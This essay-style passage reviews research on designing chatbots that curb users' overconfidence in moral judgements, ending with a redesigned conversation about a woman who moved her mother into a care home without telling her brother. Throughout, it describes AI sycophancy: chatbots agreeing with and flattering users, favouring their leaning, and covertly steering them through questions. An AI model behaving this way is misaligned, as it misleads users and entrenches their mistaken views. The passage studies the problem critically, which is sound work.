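People who expect to justify their views often think harder about them, but not always more fairly. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some believed their answers were confidential. The rest expected to defend them in a recorded conversation with another participant, whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown. Some gave their opinions before writing down their thoughts, and others did so afterward.

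The researchers scored the written thoughts for complexity. Someone who simply called capital punishment barbaric got the lowest score. Someone who considered both victims and criminals, and then supported it only for vicious crimes with no doubt about guilt, scored much higher. The results supported three predictions:

- People who knew what their audience thought moved towards its opinion.
- People who did not know, and had not yet committed themselves, thought in more complex ways and tried to anticipate objections.
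- People who had already committed themselves spent most of their effort on defending what they had said.

Complex thinking can still be mistaken, but other experiments by Tetlock bear more directly on error. Expecting to justify a judgement made people rely less on first impressions and reduced their overconfidence when they predicted someone's personality. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research and concluded that only rather special kinds of accountability encourage self-critical thinking. People need to know before they form an opinion that they will have to justify it, and their audience should be well informed, care about accuracy and have views they don't know. Tetlock and Mellers, writing about intelligence analysts for the National Academies, add that it may matter whether the audience is collaborative or adversarial and whether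 it tolerates dissent.

An ordinary chatbot is a poor audience by these standards, because many users know that it tends to agree. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also points out that flattery between people often happens in front of others, who may ridicule it, whereas only the user sees a chatbot's flattery. A tool could suggest at the start that the user will later explain her reasoning to a friend who has not heard the story, rather than to her brother, whose views she already knows.

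Timing is a bigger difficulty, because the woman has already moved her mother. Tetlock and colleagues describe a study in which managers with insecure jobs put the most money into a failing policy when they had to answer to a sceptical board. Having to justify the move could likewise lead her to defend it. But she has not yet decided whether to ring her brother, so accountability is more likely to help with that decision than with the question of blame.

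### Considerations chosen without regard to the user's view

Exercises for the user can't correct for facts that the AI has selected to please her. A designer could have the AI choose moral considerations without seeing her opinion. One copy of the model would remove the conclusion from her account and replace "I" and "my brother" with neutral labels. A second copy, given only this version, would list the moral considerations, and the user would see the whole list.

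Such a list would be independent of her view, but not necessarily balanced. Suppose it contains four independent points in her favour and two against, each twice as likely to come up if the side it favours is right. Her odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × 2² = 6, or 86%. A chatbot that always gives three points for each side would leave her at 60%, and it would give the same kind of list to someone whose brother had stolen from their mother. This false balance leaves people with well-supported views less confident than they should be. The number puzzle also supports choosing independence over contradiction, because random examples led more people to the rule than examples chosen to refute their guess did.

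Hiding the user's opinion from the chatbot can't remove bias from her account of events, because she chose what to include. The chatbot therefore also needs to describe how things may have looked to the other person involved. Chatbots that agree with the user seldom mention that person, but nobody has tested whether describing the other side is enough to keep users from becoming too sure.

Telling a model to be accurate does not seem enough to make it consider both sides. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini on 1,591 forum conflicts, each told from both sides. With no special instructions, the model judged both people not at fault in 25% of the conflicts. When told to put accuracy and independent judgement ahead of agreement, it still did so in 19%. On other questions, the same instruction had a larger effect, and the model accepted users' assumptions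 20% of the time instead of 50%.

An AI that describes the brother's side has to guess at it. If it says he felt excluded, it has invented a fact about a real person, and the woman may later treat the guess as something she knows. The AI can avoid this by asking questions such as "When did he first hear about the move?", and when it does speculate, it should say so.

### Questions instead of verdicts

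*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an AI helps people more by asking than by telling. The 204 participants read short arguments on divisive topics and judged whether the reasoning was valid. For some, the AI explained whether a conclusion followed from its premise. For others, it rephrased the same explanation as a question, asking whether the conclusion would follow if the premise were true. Participants judged the arguments more accurately with questions than with explanations or no help.

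This supports asking questions that point to a step in an argument that may not hold. A chatbot could ask the woman whether her brother's failure to ring means that he didn't want to be asked. However, the AI in the experiment knew where the flaws were, and logical validity has a right answer. Questions can also steer people covertly, as the questions from the chatbot posing as a neutral ethics coach did. It would help if users could see all the considerations behind a chatbot's questions.

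*Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) gives a philosophical argument for the same approach. If you tell a friend that it is raining, she has to trust you, but if you point to the window, she can see for herself. The paper calls advisers that have to be trusted "authority machines" and advisers that help people see for themselves "inspiration machines". It recommends Socratic assistants as the most promising kind of inspiration machine. A person who understands why something is wrong can apply that understanding to new cases, and she keeps it if the machine stops working.

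An inspiration machine can assert a claim, as long as the user treats it as something to examine. This could be hard to achieve, since experiments on moral advice found that people followed a recommendation given without reasons about as readily as one with good reasons. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai also see the opposite danger, that users won't take an assistant's questions seriously. They imagine a researcher whose colleague always jokes that her statistics are wrong. When he asks whether she checked them, she laughs, but she would check if a statistician asked the same question.

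The proposal is designed to support moral understanding and motivation, but the paper reports no test with users. Seeing for oneself is a weaker safeguard in ethics than in ordinary perception, because a mistaken moral argument can seem as clear as a sound one. Withholding a verdict therefore helps only if something else, such as a fact the user had missed or a reason against their view, gives them a chance to find the mistake.

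### Advisers from several moral traditions

A single adviser may push all its users towards one moral outlook. *AI Moral Enhancement* (Volkman and Gabriels, 2023) instead proposes several AI advisers, each trained to speak from a different wisdom tradition. One might ask the woman what members of a family owe each other, and another might ask what she can still change. Their disagreement would show her that the question is open and leave the decision to her.

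Offering users several advisers with different outlooks should protect them from the influence of any single outlook, but this is untested, and a user could keep returning to the adviser that agrees with her. If companies built all the advisers from one model with different instructions, agreement among them would be weak evidence that they were right, as it is among similar chatbots. It would probably be better for each adviser to contribute one consideration the others had missed, rather than vote.

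### Keeping a record

A written record could help users notice that their opinion has drifted. Before a conversation, the user would write down her view, how sure she is, her main reason, and what would change her mind. The last item seems the most useful. If she writes that she is relying on her brother's silence and later learns that he didn't receive the message, she will find it harder to say that his silence never mattered.

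No direct test supports this feature, though studies of calibration training are slightly encouraging. Koriat and colleagues cite one in which feedback improved people's calibration, with almost all of the improvement coming after the first round. But the improvement did not carry over to questions with different content. Such feedback also requires known answers, whereas a record of moral opinions can show that someone changed her mind but not whether she was right to do so.

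Writing a view down also commits a person to it, which may make her more inclined to defend it. The record should therefore stay private and describe the view as provisional. It should be in her own words, because she might not notice a mistake in a chatbot's summary.

### Whether users accept a less agreeable AI

A chatbot that helps people only if they keep using it may fail because they switch to one they prefer. Naveed and Fain studied this with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: accuracy-first, ordinary, mildly sycophantic, and extremely sycophantic. They told the accuracy-first version to stay respectful and to keep its position under pressure unless the user offered new evidence or a good argument. On a test in which a simulated user repeatedly defended wrong answers, 82% of the accuracy-first version's final answers were correct, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the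 extremely sycophantic one.

The researchers then had 200 people talk with one of the versions about three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. The table shows average ratings out of five.

| Rating | Accuracy-first version | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 3.76 | 4.41 |
| Trust | 3.73 | 4.26 |

People also found the accuracy-first version less respectful than each of the others. Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the ordinary one on any of these ratings, which fits other evidence that users don't want more agreement than they already get.

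The accuracy-first version may have reduced entrenchment in some users. Its users became less confident in 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary version. But the difference across all four versions narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056 after correction for multiple tests). Users of the extremely sycophantic version also lost confidence in 9.7% of discussions, so the low figure for the ordinary version may partly be chance. Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the versions did not differ significantly in this. An accurate chatbot evidently does not stop people from becoming surer, and nobody knows how much of the rise was justified.

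An AI that doesn't defer to users isn't necessarily neutral. Compared with users of the ordinary version, users of the accuracy-first version moved towards disagreeing with the three proposals. If most users began in favour, the AI may have caused this shift by questioning whatever they told it. Alternatively, it may have been biased against the proposals.

It is also unclear whether the lower ratings came from how often the AI agreed or how it spoke, since the instructions changed both. If a colder manner lowered the ratings, designers could fix much of the problem by having the AI acknowledge feelings warmly without endorsing the user's conclusion. A collaborative tone might keep users in the conversation, but it is unlikely to correct mistakes on its own, since tone made little difference to people who defended their own view against an AI.

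A design that reduces entrenchment can still help overall even if it drives some users away. Suppose 30% of users currently end up with unjustified confidence, and a new design cuts this to 20% but drives 40% of users to a rival that is no better than the old design. The overall rate is then 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 30% = 24%, which is still below the original 30%. The benefit disappears if the rival is much worse, or if the company sees its users leaving and withdraws the design.

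Challenging users may also be paternalistic. A woman who has had a terrible month may want comfort, and it can be presumptuous for an AI to decide that she needs an objection. The simplest solution is to ask her what she wants, but the people most confident in a mistaken conclusion are probably the least likely to ask for criticism, so a purely optional feature would miss many of them. Asking one contrary question that users can skip seems a reasonable default. This interferes less with their judgement than quietly selecting facts to suit them. If they ask directly for the AI's opinion, it should give one and explain its reasons and the gaps in them.

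### What developers' rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic have already published rules that favour some of these features. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to flatter users or always agree with them, and not to change their position on facts to suit the wording of a question. On moral questions, they ask for relevant context and differing perspectives, but say that some questions, particularly about violations of fundamental human rights, have clear right answers. That exception is a sensible guard against false balance. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude also rules out sycophancy. It asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage independent thinking.

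These rules describe what the companies want, but models do not always follow them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's test, recent models from both companies still favoured the user's leaning. The rule about encouraging independent thinking is also vague enough that a chatbot could satisfy it by asking the woman for three more reasons in her favour. A more useful rule would require a model to raise the same considerations whichever sibling is asking, and outsiders could check whether it did.

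### How the features compare

| Feature | Best evidence | Tested with AI on moral questions? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a reason against one's view | Better calibration on quiz questions | No known test | Can weaken sound views |
| Listing missing facts | Less overconfidence on quiz questions | No known test | Some facts are unobtainable |
| Considering the opposite | Reduced bias in 1984, but not in 2023 | No known test | May do nothing |
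| Explaining the opposite | Discredited beliefs survived less | No known test | May create another unfounded theory |
| Expecting to justify oneself | More complex thinking before commitment | No known test | Defensiveness after commitment |
| Considerations independent of the user's view | More discoveries in the number puzzle | No known test | The model's own bias remains |
| Describing the absent person's side | Indirect | Not separately | The AI may invent motives |
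| Questions instead of explanations | Better detection of invalid arguments | Partly, on the logic of divisive arguments | Questions can steer |
| Putting accuracy before agreement | More correct answers under pressure | Only on policy proposals | Lower trust and satisfaction |
| Advisers from several traditions | None | No known test | Users may pick an ally |
| Record of confidence and reasons | None direct | No known test | Writing a view down may harden it |

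The features in the first two rows have the best evidence for reducing overconfidence itself, and both exercises take little effort. The case for independent considerations is more theoretical, but that feature addresses what causes the problem in the models of sycophancy.

### The care-home conversation redesigned

Suppose the woman now opens a chatbot built this way and asks whether she wronged her brother. The chatbot says arranging all this alone sounds exhausting, and asks what she still has to decide. She says she doesn't know whether to ring him. It asks how sure she is that she did nothing wrong, and why. She writes that she is 60% sure, mainly because he never answered her message about the care home.

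The chatbot asks what she doesn't know that could change her answer, and she says she can't be certain he read the message. It then asks how confident she would be in each case, and she says 80% if he read it and 30% if he didn't. These figures fit her present 60% only if she thinks there is a 60% chance he read it, because 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60. If she had said she was almost certain he had read it, the chatbot could have pointed out that her numbers were inconsistent.

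She finds the message in the drafts folder on her phone, so she lowers her confidence to 30%. If she had found it marked as read, she would have raised her confidence to 80%, and that increase would not have been entrenchment.

Next, the chatbot asks for the best reason to think that her brother has a fair complaint. She replies that she had three weeks to ring him. The chatbot waits for this answer before showing her the considerations it drew up without knowing her opinion. Two of them favour her: she did most of the caring, and the home had only one free place. Another is that a call would have taken ten minutes. The chatbot adds that her brother may know something about their mother's wishes, and labels this a guess.

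The woman objects that he never rings anyone. The chatbot answers that his habits explain why he didn't ring her, but not why she didn't ring him, and that it would think differently if she had tried to reach him and failed. When she asks what it thinks of her, it says that on her account she probably should have told him, but that it has heard only one side and he could correct it on what he knew and wanted.

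The AI suggests that the user first explain the situation to a friend who hasn't heard about it, then ask her brother what he would have wanted. Before closing the window, she adds to her notes that she is 30% sure she did nothing wrong, and that she would change her mind if her brother said he had been glad to leave the decision to her.
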